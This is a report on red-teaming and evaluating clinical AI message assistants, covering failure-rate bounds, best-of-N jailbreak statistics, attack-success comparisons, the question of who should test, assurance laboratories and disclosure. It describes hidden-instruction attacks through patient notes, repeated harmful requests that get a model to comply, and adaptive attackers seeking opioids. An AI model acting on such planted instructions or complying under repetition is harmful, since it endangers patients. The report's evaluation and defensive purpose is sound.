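A result of "no failures in 300 attempts" may be compatible with a failure rate of one in 15, or 6.7%. If a system received a hypothetical 500 messages a year with a medically important false premise, a 1% rate would mean about 5 failures a year, and a 6.7% rate about 33.

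The value of ρ is an assumption. Testers can't estimate it from a test with no failures, because every run gave the same result, so they have to take it from an earlier test in which some runs failed. If they have no such test, they should report the bounds for the whole range of ρ. In the example, the bound before the grader correction is 1.0% if ρ is 0 and 9.5% if ρ is 1, when the 300 attempts count as 30.

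The value of 0.5 isn't especially pessimistic. It makes the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, about 2.3 times as large as it would be for independent attempts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites a factor of more than 3 when the calculation allows for repeated sampling of the same question, and credits the method to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

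The grader's 80% sensitivity is also uncertain. If pharmacists had checked it on only 50 known failures, of which it caught 40, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 67%, which would put the final bound at about 8%. The bound would be higher still if the grader tended to miss the most dangerous failures, like the grader that gave too much credit to kindly worded answers about chest pain.

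Testers can learn much more from the same effort by writing more scenarios. With 100 scenarios run three times each, the bound before the grader correction would be 2.0% instead of 5.3%. To support the original claim of less than 1% with the same grader, they would need no recorded failures on 373 scenarios run once each, or on 206 scenarios run ten times each, which is 2,060 runs. Repeats are most useful after a scenario has failed, to measure how often it fails.

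All these bounds also require the scenarios to represent the messages the claim covers. Testing a system with thirty false claims about blood pressure tablets doesn't show how it handles false claims about insulin, however many times the testers repeat the test.

### Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

A failure that is rare in one attempt can be likely over many. If each attempt has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of at least one failure in *k* independent attempts is:

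1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of failure, 50 attempts give about a 39% chance of at least one failure. At 6.7% per attempt, that chance rises to 97%. The attempts could come from 50 honest patients who each misremember a dose, with no attacker involved.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of making the assistant fail, which is often untrue. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows the chance to vary between requests, and treats attempts on randomly chosen requests separately from repeated attempts on a single one. Suppose one message in 50 makes the assistant fail half the time and the others never do. The average is still 1%, and 50 randomly chosen messages still have a 39% chance of producing a failure. But a person who picks one message at random and sends it 50 times has only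 about a 2% chance of success, because it is probably one of the 49 harmless ones. Anyone who picks the harmful one will almost certainly succeed, and can share it with others.

Simply repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a model to comply. In an experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, researchers gave a model each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, using the default settings and no special wording to get round its safeguards. When they read the answers, they found that the model had complied at least once with about 42% of the requests. The paper concludes that a meaningful safety guarantee has to cover the cumulative chance of failure over repeated attempts.

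None of these calculations covers an attacker who adapts. A bound calculated from sampled messages applies only to further messages from the same source. Someone who wants opioids reads each refusal, changes the story and keeps whatever gets a better response, so their messages aren't a random sample. They could succeed on the fifth try even if the testers accurately reported 300 attempts without an unsafe response.

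Testers can measure this threat by letting skilled people adapt in the same way. They have to count each adaptive attack, with its fixed budget, as one trial, as *Cortex* does, rather than as a set of independent attempts. If testers run 60 separate campaigns against the message assistant, each with up to 50 messages, and all of them fail, that is 60 trials rather than 3,000. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is then 4.9%. This bound applies to attackers with about the same skill, access and patience as the testers. The campaigns must also be reasonably independent, so 60 campaigns by one engineer using the same trick would count as far fewer than 60 trials.

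No number of red-team campaigns can show that a model will resist every attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work indicating that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They borrow a more modest aim from computer security: making an attack take more effort than it is worth. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker, since someone who resells opioids may keep trying after a bored patient has given up.

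Claims about the refill tool can be much stronger. If the tool should accept only the prescribed strength, testers can try every other strength on its list, and an engineer can read the few lines of code that enforce the rule. This is another reason to put the limit in ordinary software, because a hospital can check every item on a short list but only a sample of a model's possible answers.

### When attack success rates can be compared

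Hospitals choosing between products will want to compare attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons often don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say the two rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement of its own quantity.

A medical example illustrates the first condition. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, nobody would accept that the new drug was better, however large the trial. Yet AI researchers make similar comparisons. One published study reported an 89% success rate for its attack against a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for a rival method. To test their own method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that response was harmful.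 They generated only one response per request for the rival method. If each response has even a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the study to find what caused the high figure. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, while the chance of at least one success in many tries rose. In a separate experiment, they sent plain harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more varied, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 elaborate attacks on that model. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but the elaborate attack may have added less than its success rate suggested.

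Suppose a hospital is comparing two sales brochures, and vendor A reports a 2% attack success rate while vendor B reports 6%. Vendor A made one attempt per scenario. Vendor B made five and counted the scenario as failed if any attempt succeeded. Five independent attempts at 2% each would give vendor A a rate of 9.6% by vendor B's method, so the product with the lower published rate may be less secure.

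The second condition, validity, can fail because the test's prompts are not actually harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included ten about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. A medical test would have the same fault if it counted a nurse's question about the maximum dose of paracetamol as an attack.

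Validity can also fail because the grader makes different errors on different products. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two products each fail exactly half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but it reports a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens because it makes more false alarms on the first product and misses more failures on the second. A longer or more apologetic writing style might cause such a difference. Testers should therefore measure the grader's misses and false alarms separately for each product, since its overall accuracy won't reveal the problem.

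The instructions given to testers also change the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, then reports a simulation in which an AI attacker received 45 versions of the instructions. The attacker and the attack method stayed the same, and the analysis covered 20,812 attacks on five models.

| Instructions | Attack success rate |
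|---|---|
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples of the target behaviour | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |

The type of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of model. Changing the harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the model shifted them by about 1.31.

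The evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker than the table suggests. The instructions came from only five original templates, and each template either had examples or didn't, so some other feature of the templates may explain the difference. The attackers were also models rather than clinicians, and none of the harms was specifically clinical. But if the result on definitions holds for people, attackers who receive a precise definition of failure may find fewer failures. Graders still need that definition, so testers could give the full version only to them.

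A fair comparison of two message assistants would use the same scenarios, number of attempts, access and instructions for both, and would check the grader on each. The attacks may need to differ. If testers develop their attacks on vendor A's product and reuse them on vendor B's, vendor B has an advantage because nobody has looked for its product's particular weaknesses. It would be fairer to give the testers equal time to adapt their attacks to each product.

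### The "security theater" dispute

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argues that when developers and officials present red teaming as the answer to every AI risk, they come close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The paper examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises on systems including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude.

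All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision against release. Only three resulted in public examples of the harmful output. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found, and many weaknesses described in the research papers persisted after the researchers had told the companies. The paper warns that red teaming could become a stamp of approval, with the exercise itself offered as assurance.

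The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the phrase "security theater" suggests. A developer can reasonably release a model after fixing what testers found, so the six releases don't prove that the exercises were pointless. The paper relied on public documents and acknowledges that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. It also found that, in every case, red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Its main criticism is that outsiders can't tell whether an exercise was effective.

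*Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes a more political version of the argument. It argues that because developers can adjust the threat model to suit their own idea of safety, they can always answer public concern by pointing to a red-team exercise already under way. A clinical vendor could do this honestly by testing thoroughly for offensive language and hardly at all for wrong doses.

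Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red teaming works, citing *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* among others. They answer some of it by arguing that people misunderstand the purpose of red teaming. Benchmarks measure predefined harms and make models easy to compare. Red teamers look for new harms in a particular product, which takes more human work and doesn't produce a safety score.

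Microsoft's paper on red teaming describes an AI application that processed video with an outdated component. The red team found that an attacker could use a malicious file to reach internal systems, and the product's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. This exercise clearly improved security, but the flaw was a conventional software one, and none of the paper's other four case studies describes a repair. Microsoft also chose the cases from more than 80 of its own operations, so they show that red teaming can work but not how often it does.

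A different reply is that AI red teams should copy the habits of older security teams. In the arrangement Sinha and colleagues describe, the organisation that commissions the test sets the scope, the threats and the form of the results. The testers must demonstrate each weakness and argue fairly for its seriousness, and the organisation must then work with them on a remedy. Sinha and colleagues say AI red teaming has not yet shown the same commitment. For the message assistant, such an agreement would at least name the person who has to respond when a pharmacist reports a dangerous draft.

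Several later proposals are meant to help distinguish real exercises from empty ones. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer and colleagues, recommends reporting at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations there were. It also recommends publishing the instructions, or a description of them if the exact words would help attackers. *Reality Check* (2025) calls for tests with longer conversations and more languages, testers from a wider range of backgrounds, and agreed measures of effectiveness. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes red teaming as "not a silver bullet" but proposes public exercises run by third parties.

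McCaslin and colleagues have come closest to a usable form, with a three-page template and a scoring guide. They note that the score reflects the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a vendor could score well by fully describing a poor test. That would still be an improvement for the hospital, which could see, for example, that the testers had spent three days on 30 scenarios.

Critics and defenders of red teaming agree that it can't guarantee safety. Whether a test is real or just for show depends mostly on whether a bad result could change anything. A hospital can check this before the test begins by asking the vendor which result would delay the launch. If the vendor can't name one, the test is unlikely to affect the decision to launch.

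### Claims that a test cannot support

Even a test that meets every criterion cannot show that a system has no serious weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". For example, testers who spent two weeks on false doses would have no evidence about whether the assistant gives worse advice to patients who write in Spanish.

A test alone cannot predict how many patients will be harmed, because that also depends on how many false or hostile messages arrive and how many bad drafts clinicians catch.

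Adversarial tests can't establish clinical benefit. An AI assistant that resists every attack might still leave patients no healthier, or make them wait longer for a reply. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without it, preferably in a randomised trial. A tool that fails an adversarial test may still do more good than harm if the hospital can contain the weakness.

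Checking whether data is used lawfully still requires an audit. A red team can show that the assistant reveals one patient's details to another, but the vendor may be misusing the hospital's data even if the assistant reveals nothing.

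## Who should run the tests

A test can delay a launch only if the testers can find the weakness and are free to report it. Few testers can do both. A vendor's engineer can see every part of the message assistant but may have no say over its release, while a university researcher can publish whatever she finds but may never get access to the system.

### The candidates

| Tester | Access | Skills | Independence | Who pays | Legal exposure |
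|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything except each hospital's own set-up | Strong on the model, variable on medicine | Lowest | The developer, then buyers through the price | Already answers for the product, and a finding it ignored could count against it |
| Firm the developer pays | Whatever the contract allows | Usually strong on security, often weaker on medicine | Limited, since the developer can hire someone else next time | The developer | Usually capped by contract |
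| Hospital | Its own records, permissions and clinicians, but rarely the model's internals | Strong on medicine, but security staff are scarce in small hospitals | Fairly high before purchase, lower once managers have backed the product | The hospital | Answers for the care it gives |
| Accredited laboratory | A full copy, if developers agree to supply one | Can employ both kinds of expert | Depends on who owns and pays it | Developers, hospitals or both | Unclear if a hospital relies on a mistaken report |
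| Regulator or public institute | Documents, and sometimes the product | Strong, but with few staff | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Taxpayers or fees | Usually low |
| Unaffiliated researchers | Often only the public product | Very uneven | Highest | Grants, or their own time | Possible claims that they broke the terms of use or the law |

The developer can test earliest and most often. It can run its saved test cases every night, test with the filters off, and fix a fault before any patient encounters it. No outsider could keep up with a product that changes every few weeks. The developer also has a commercial reason to test thoroughly, because one widely reported death could cost more than years of testing.

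A testing firm hired by the developer has seen how other companies' products fail. It can often examine source code that the developer would refuse to show a university, because it has signed a confidentiality agreement. The FDA advises developers to submit the firm's original report, which makes it harder for them to soften the findings, although the developer still decides what the firm tests.

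Only a hospital can test exactly what its patients will get. The Michigan researchers found how many sepsis cases Epic's model missed by running it on their own hospital's records. A hospital can also measure how many bad drafts its nurses and doctors catch.

Pharmacists and security engineers at an accredited laboratory could work together to test a product once for hundreds of hospitals. The laboratory could also test every vendor's product the same way, so that hospitals could compare the results. Accreditation is a formal check that a laboratory is competent and impartial, so each hospital would not need to assess the laboratory itself.

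Of the possible testers, only a regulator can keep an unsafe product off the market. A public institute without that power can still test products that no customer would pay to have tested. For example, NIH, the US government's medical research agency, has run a pilot with MITRE on how to check AI used in research. However, the FDA lacked staff and resources, so the Biden administration supported an industry-led alternative, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. The FDA's authority over AI tools is also limited to those that meet the legal definition of a device, which probably excludes many note-writing tools.

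Unaffiliated researchers can investigate questions that a vendor would prefer to avoid, and publish the answers. Mount Sinai's evaluation of ChatGPT Health appeared the month after the product launched. The Korean study of hidden instructions reported exact counts and controls, which is more than most vendors publish.

### Access, independence and profit

The testers with the best access generally have the least incentive to find serious problems. If the message assistant can follow an instruction hidden in another hospital's note, the developer's engineers could discover this in an afternoon, since they control the retrieval software and can put any text into a test record. But reporting the weakness might delay a sale, and if the company then didn't fix it, the written report could become evidence in a lawsuit. The problem could go unreported without anyone lying if a manager left hidden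 instructions out of the test's scope.

An outside researcher won't lose a sale if the system fails, but she can't put a note in a patient's record to test it. She can test the vendor's public chatbot, if there is one, or the underlying model. The vendor can reply that the hospital version has different instructions and better filters, which may well be true, but she can't check.

A developer could sign a contract giving outside testers a full copy of the system with synthetic patient data, on condition that they keep trade secrets confidential and report weaknesses privately before publishing. A hospital could require the developer's internal test results, including what was tested and what failed, before signing a purchase contract.

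Commercial testers have a further conflict of interest, which varies with the customer. A firm that works for vendors benefits from a reputation for clean reports. A firm that attacks a well-known product uninvited benefits from alarming ones, because publicity brings in customers. Companies that sell AI oversight to hospitals also gain when hospitals worry. Mara Lederman, chief operating officer of one such company, Signal1, told Fierce Healthcare that health systems were having a "moment of reckoning" about tools they had adopted quickly. She is probably right, though she has a commercial interest in the claim.

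A reproducible failure is real even if the firm reporting it benefits from causing alarm. The firm is more likely to mislead by leaving things out. For example, it might report one unsafe answer but not the 1,999 acceptable answers that came before it. A hospital should ask how many attempts the firm made, then try the attack on its own system.

### Why each installation needs its own test

The same message assistant can fail differently at two hospitals, so a laboratory test of the vendor's standard version would not accurately describe either one. Suppose the first hospital's assistant reads notes from other hospitals, uses an account that can open any chart, and has its refill limit switched on. That hospital is more exposed to hidden instructions and privacy breaches. The second hospital's assistant reads only local notes and can open only the chart of the patient who wrote, but someone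 switched off the refill limit during installation and forgot about it. That hospital is more exposed to double doses.

Hospitals also change the model's instructions, for instance to shorten replies, and a shorter reply may omit its safety warning. Their clinicians differ in how carefully they review drafts. For predictive models, patients differ between hospitals, which is why the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes evaluation on a hospital's own data as essential for validating safety and effectiveness.

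Few hospitals could afford to do all of this themselves. The worked example of an adequate test took two pharmacists and an engineer ten working days, or 30 person-days. Repeating it annually for 50 tools would take 1,500 person-days, the work of about seven full-time staff, and Lederman describes health systems going from 50 tools to 100 and then 300. Testing on this scale would be hard for a critical access hospital, the US category for small and remote hospitals, which has at most 25 beds. Even a rich hospital can struggle. Brian Anderson, who leads the industry body CHAI, told Fierce Healthcare that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

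### How many hospitals evaluate their tools

The best evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of US hospitals, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed for the federal health department in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their health records. Of those, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them.

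The figures fall when they include only hospitals that did this for all or most of their models, which appears to be how the survey analysis breaks them down by type of hospital:

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Checks after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |

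An earlier study of the 2023 survey reported much lower figures, probably because it counted hospitals differently. According to Healthcare Dive, the study found that only 61% of hospitals had tested their models' accuracy locally and 44% had tested for bias. The federal analysis of the same year found that 80% of hospitals had evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 73% had done so for bias, but only 63% and 44% had evaluated all or most of them.

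The gap between rich and poor hospitals in evaluating AI may be growing. From 2023 to 2024, the share that evaluated their predictive AI for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in larger systems but fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. The fall could be chance, because only about 170 of the independent hospitals that answered in 2024 used predictive AI, but the difference between the two groups is too large to dismiss as chance. The earlier study also linked local evaluation to high operating margins, according to Healthcare Dive.

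Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models that predict inpatients' risks than models used for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers thought this might reflect a mistaken belief that administrative tools carry less risk. Hospitals could easily make the same mistake about the refill queue.

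Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and only about half of those invited in 2024 replied. The question also concerns accuracy, bias and monitoring, so a hospital could truthfully answer "all models" without ever trying to make one fail. It is also unclear who does the work. In 2024, 66% of hospitals said a dedicated committee was accountable for evaluation, and only 41% named IT staff, who would probably have to set up any adversarial test.

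The 2023 and 2024 evaluation figures don't cover generative AI, such as the message assistant. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals already had generative AI in their records, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. In this year's survey, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks hospitals about generative AI and about agents that complete tasks autonomously. It also asks for what share of their tools they have information on development and testing, which should show how many hospitals are relying on tests they have never seen.

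### The dispute over assurance laboratories

In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed a public-private network of laboratories that would independently test models by agreed methods and share reports on their performance over time and at different sites. They argued that many groups had written guidance on evaluating health AI, but that no public, nationwide mechanism existed for applying it. They also named alternatives, including local, commercial and government-run laboratories, and suggested starting with a few that tried different approaches, as Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports.

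CHAI, whose leaders wrote the proposal, took on building the network. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* describes a plan for a public registry of report cards and about 30 laboratories that would have evaluated models before, during and after deployment. Most of this work would have been performance evaluation, but a laboratory with a working copy of a product could also have attacked it.

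Critics first objected to conflicts of interest. According to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*, the laboratories were to be located at member institutions such as Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford. Large academic hospitals develop their own AI tools, so a laboratory might have evaluated a rival's product and learned its secrets. CHAI's founding members also included Microsoft and Amazon, and some startups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee.

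The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) replied in *Building Trust in Health AI* that certified laboratories would be independent. Its members also discussed how laboratories should disclose conflicts of interest, which would have told hospitals about a laboratory's stake in the result without removing it. The first certified partnership handled trade secrets better. BeeKeeperAI, a software company, runs a vendor's heart failure model in a secure environment on de-identified data from the medical schools of Mount Sinai and Morehouse. But Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* points out that the partnership can't provide local validation for individual health systems.

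The burden on small firms drew as much criticism. The investment firm a16z and others argued that the large companies and hospitals behind CHAI would gain control over which products reached the market. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups into joining, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. CHAI says anyone can join, and Anderson denies that it is a gatekeeper.

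These replies don't fully answer the objection, because a voluntary certificate becomes compulsory in practice if big hospitals refuse to buy without it. But a startup with no reputation might gain the most from a credible test, especially if one report replaced dozens of separate hospital reviews. Whether it came out ahead would depend on the fee and the waiting time.

The most heated dispute was over federal legitimacy. Two HHS officials sat on CHAI's board as non-voting members until July 2024. Gizmodo reports that Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture" at a hearing in May 2024. In an October 2025 Washington Examiner opinion article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, O'Neill and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, accused the Biden administration of giving CHAI the power to regulate startups. They said HHS would not make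 taxpayers fund assurance laboratories.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) describes the laboratories as "not part of any government regulatory process". CHAI has the stronger case on the facts, since the laboratories never had legal authority over anyone. But the critics had some reason to worry about what might come next. In January 2025, HHS published a plan that considered rules to support public-private validation of AI and cited the proposal by Shah and colleagues.

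The network had already failed by the time O'Neill and Makary wrote their article. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed around the start of 2025 because hospitals wanted help monitoring the tools they already used more than they wanted tests before purchase. He now calls the concept a misstep. His account may oversimplify what happened, since he told members in June 2025 that the laboratories were "not dead". Money was probably also part of the problem. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who the laboratories' customers were, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would see the results.

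In late 2026, no national testing network exists. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has moved towards governance advice and commercial partners, and in February 2026 it told some of those partners to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI. It has since convened a cybersecurity group of nearly 100 members, which plans to publish defensive and offensive playbooks at the end of the year (Coalition for Health AI, 2026). These may help hospitals run their own tests. CHAI's independence from model developers is still questionable, because a programme it announced in July for public health agencies uses licences donated by OpenAI and Anthropic.

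Smaller schemes have partly filled the gap. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for predictive AI in heart disease, which resembles the original idea on a much smaller scale. Anderson has meanwhile turned to state sandboxes, which let companies try products under relaxed rules and state supervision. In *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reports Anderson's view that the biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work, rather than policy.

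### Dividing the work

There is still a case for sharing tests, even though one network failed. Many questions about the message assistant have nearly the same answer everywhere it is used, so a laboratory could answer them once for each version.

| Subject | Shared laboratory | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| False medical claims | Hundreds of scenarios, with a grader checked by clinicians | About 30 of the same scenarios, run on the local system |
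| Hidden instructions | Attacks through messages, notes and images | A check of which outside documents the assistant can read |
| Access | Whether the software can enforce limits | Whether the assistant's account here can open other patients' charts |
| Refill tool | Every strength on the standard list | Whether the limit is on, and matches the local drug list |
| Clinician review | A test method and a set of flawed drafts | The catch rate among the clinicians who will use it |

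Sharing the testing could save a lot of work. If 200 hospitals each spent 30 person-days testing the same product, the total would be 6,000 person-days. If one laboratory spent 120 person-days on a more thorough test and each hospital then spent three on basic local checks, the total would be 720. Properly testing how often clinicians catch the system's errors would take longer than those local checks, so small hospitals might have to share that work too.

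Thirty local scenarios with no failures would rule out a failure rate above about 10%, with 95% confidence, if the scenarios are independent and the grading is accurate. That bound is too weak to establish safety, but the test would catch an installation much worse than the one the laboratory tested.

When a laboratory and a hospital divide the testing, each may assume the other has checked something. If the laboratory tested the assistant with its refill limit on, a good result means little at a hospital that has turned the limit off. The laboratory's report should therefore list every setting the result depends on, and someone at the hospital should check each one before launch.

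A hospital with no suitable staff could ask a larger hospital nearby or a state university to do the checks remotely. The laboratory could also test the most common set-ups. In the survey, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI got at least some of it from their record supplier, so testing a few set-ups might cover many small hospitals.

### Payment, accreditation and choice

Since HHS has ruled out federal money for assurance laboratories, developers or hospitals would probably have to pay. Developers can spread the cost over all their customers. But if a developer also picks the laboratory, laboratories have a reason to be lenient. Developers already pay accredited laboratories to test health-record software for federal certification, but accreditation alone didn't stop eClinicalWorks from allegedly passing by preparing its program for test questions it knew in advance.

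Hospitals could pay for the tests jointly, through the groups that negotiate their purchases. They would then control the scope and receive the full report. However, hospitals that refused to contribute would still benefit when the developer fixed its product. It may be better for developers to pay into a common fund, with fees scaled to revenue so that they don't shut out startups, and for a body representing hospitals to assign the laboratory. A developer could object to a laboratory that works for a competitor but could not choose the replacement.

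An accreditor would normally start with documents, such as the laboratory's methods, staff qualifications and ownership. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, covers competence and impartiality in general but doesn't explain how to attack a language model, so the accreditor should also test the laboratory's skill at finding weaknesses. Outside bodies already check medical laboratories' accuracy by sending them samples with known contents. An accreditor could do the same with two copies of a fictitious message assistant, one with ten planted weaknesses and the other with them repaired. A lenient laboratory would miss many of the ten, and an alarmist one would report some of them in the repaired copy.

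### State rules and Utah's outside evaluators

State legislation aimed at developers of the largest AI models affects clinical systems only indirectly. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A company that built a refill assistant on such a model would probably have had no duties under the bill. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses the same threshold and would bar states from imposing audit duties on developers, although more protective state laws could stand, according to one sponsor's summary.

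Utah has more influence over clinical AI through its sandbox because it can set conditions for taking part. In June 2026, the state's AI office told Reason (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*) that it was "exploring the role of third-party auditors" to help develop a standard process with transparent reporting. On 5 October it announced a network of outside evaluators along with three new clinical pilots. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the evaluators are meant to test whether the technology is safe and useful for patients. Mark Sendak, who runs the company Vega Health, said the evaluators would assess products independently.

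The state also signed agreements that let Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health test AI tools and report what they find, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Utah now has most of what it needs to divide the work among the state, which sets conditions, outside evaluators, who assess products, and hospitals, which test them in use. How well this works will depend on who pays the evaluators, whether they may attack the products, and whether the state acts on bad results.

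One of the new pilots has a natural point for such a decision. August AI's system will renew existing prescriptions. At first, licensed prescribers will review each renewal before it reaches the patient, but in later phases they will review renewals only afterwards (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). An evaluator could test the system without the prescriber before that change, because after it a wrong renewal could reach the patient before any clinician sees it.

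## How results are disclosed, and the dispute over Utah's prescription system

An evaluator who found a way to make August AI's system renew the wrong prescription would have to decide whom to tell first, how much to say and when to tell everyone else. The standard practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the weakness privately to the developer and publishes it after an agreed or announced period. This works well for a faulty login page but less well for a model that sometimes gives bad advice, as a dispute involving Utah's first prescription pilot showed in early 2026.

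### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Suppose a researcher has two patient accounts of her own and finds that the message assistant's portal lets her open one account's chart while logged in to the other. She looks for the vendor's security contact, which a well-prepared company publishes along with a policy on what outsiders may test. She reports the product's version, the date, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the harm it could do.

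The vendor acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and agrees on a publication date with the researcher. If the vendor doesn't reply, the researcher can ask a coordinator to step in. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if the vendor has no fix ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. The private period gives the vendor time to protect users before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline stops the vendor from delaying publication indefinitely.

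Once the repair is out, the vendor and the researcher publish what they know. The flaw usually gets a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. A hospital with several hundred products may hear about one flaw from the vendor, a government alert and its own scanning software, and its staff can use the number to tell that all three reports describe the same flaw.

### What device makers must do

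Section 524B requires manufacturers of connected medical devices to include a version of this process in their plans for handling vulnerabilities. The FDA recommends that the plans also state who is responsible, which sources they monitor and how long they need to release a fix.

The FDA's older guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), gives manufacturers a reason to act quickly. A manufacturer that corrects a device because of an unacceptable risk to patients normally has to report the correction to the FDA. The FDA does not intend to enforce this duty if the flaw has caused no known deaths or serious harm and the manufacturer tells customers within 30 days, fixes the flaw within 60, and belongs to an organisation that shares information about threats.

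The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US government, publishes advisories on medical devices. Each advisory lists the CVE numbers, the affected versions and what hospitals can do. An advisory can help even when no patch exists. In January 2025, CISA and the FDA warned that a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec could send patients' data to an outside address and let outsiders control the device. There was no patch, so the FDA advised users to take the monitors off the network and to stop using any that depended on remote monitoring.

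An advisory on a clinical AI system could work the same way, for instance by recommending that hospitals switch off an assistant's access to outside notes until the vendor restricts that access. But section 524B covers only devices, so the vendor of a note-writing tool may have no legal duty to accept a report from an outsider.

### Why model behaviour fits badly

A vendor may be unable to reproduce a model's failure even though the report is correct. Suppose the message assistant accepts a certain false dose in 25% of runs. An engineer who tries the message three times has a 42% chance of seeing three good answers and closing the report. The finder should therefore state the number of failed runs and the total number of runs, and the vendor should run the message at least as many times in total. Both should also record the exact version.

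Testers also have more trouble deciding whom to tell about a weakness in a language model. The login flaw is in one vendor's product, but a model's weakness may affect every product built on it, and perhaps competing models too. A tester who tells only the vendor of the message assistant leaves the other products exposed, but if she tells forty companies, one of them will probably leak the report.

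Coordinated disclosure can still work when one company is clearly responsible. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT could output parts of its training data. They told OpenAI and published 90 days later.

Disclosure is difficult mainly because many failures can't be fully fixed. A tester who waits for a complete fix may never publish, but publishing on a fixed date may release an attack that still works. The tester and vendor would do better to agree on a deadline and a measurable target, such as a failure rate below 1% on a retest or a fixed limit in the refill tool that makes the bad answer harmless. The tester could then publish when the vendor meets the target or the deadline passes, whichever comes first, and state which happened.

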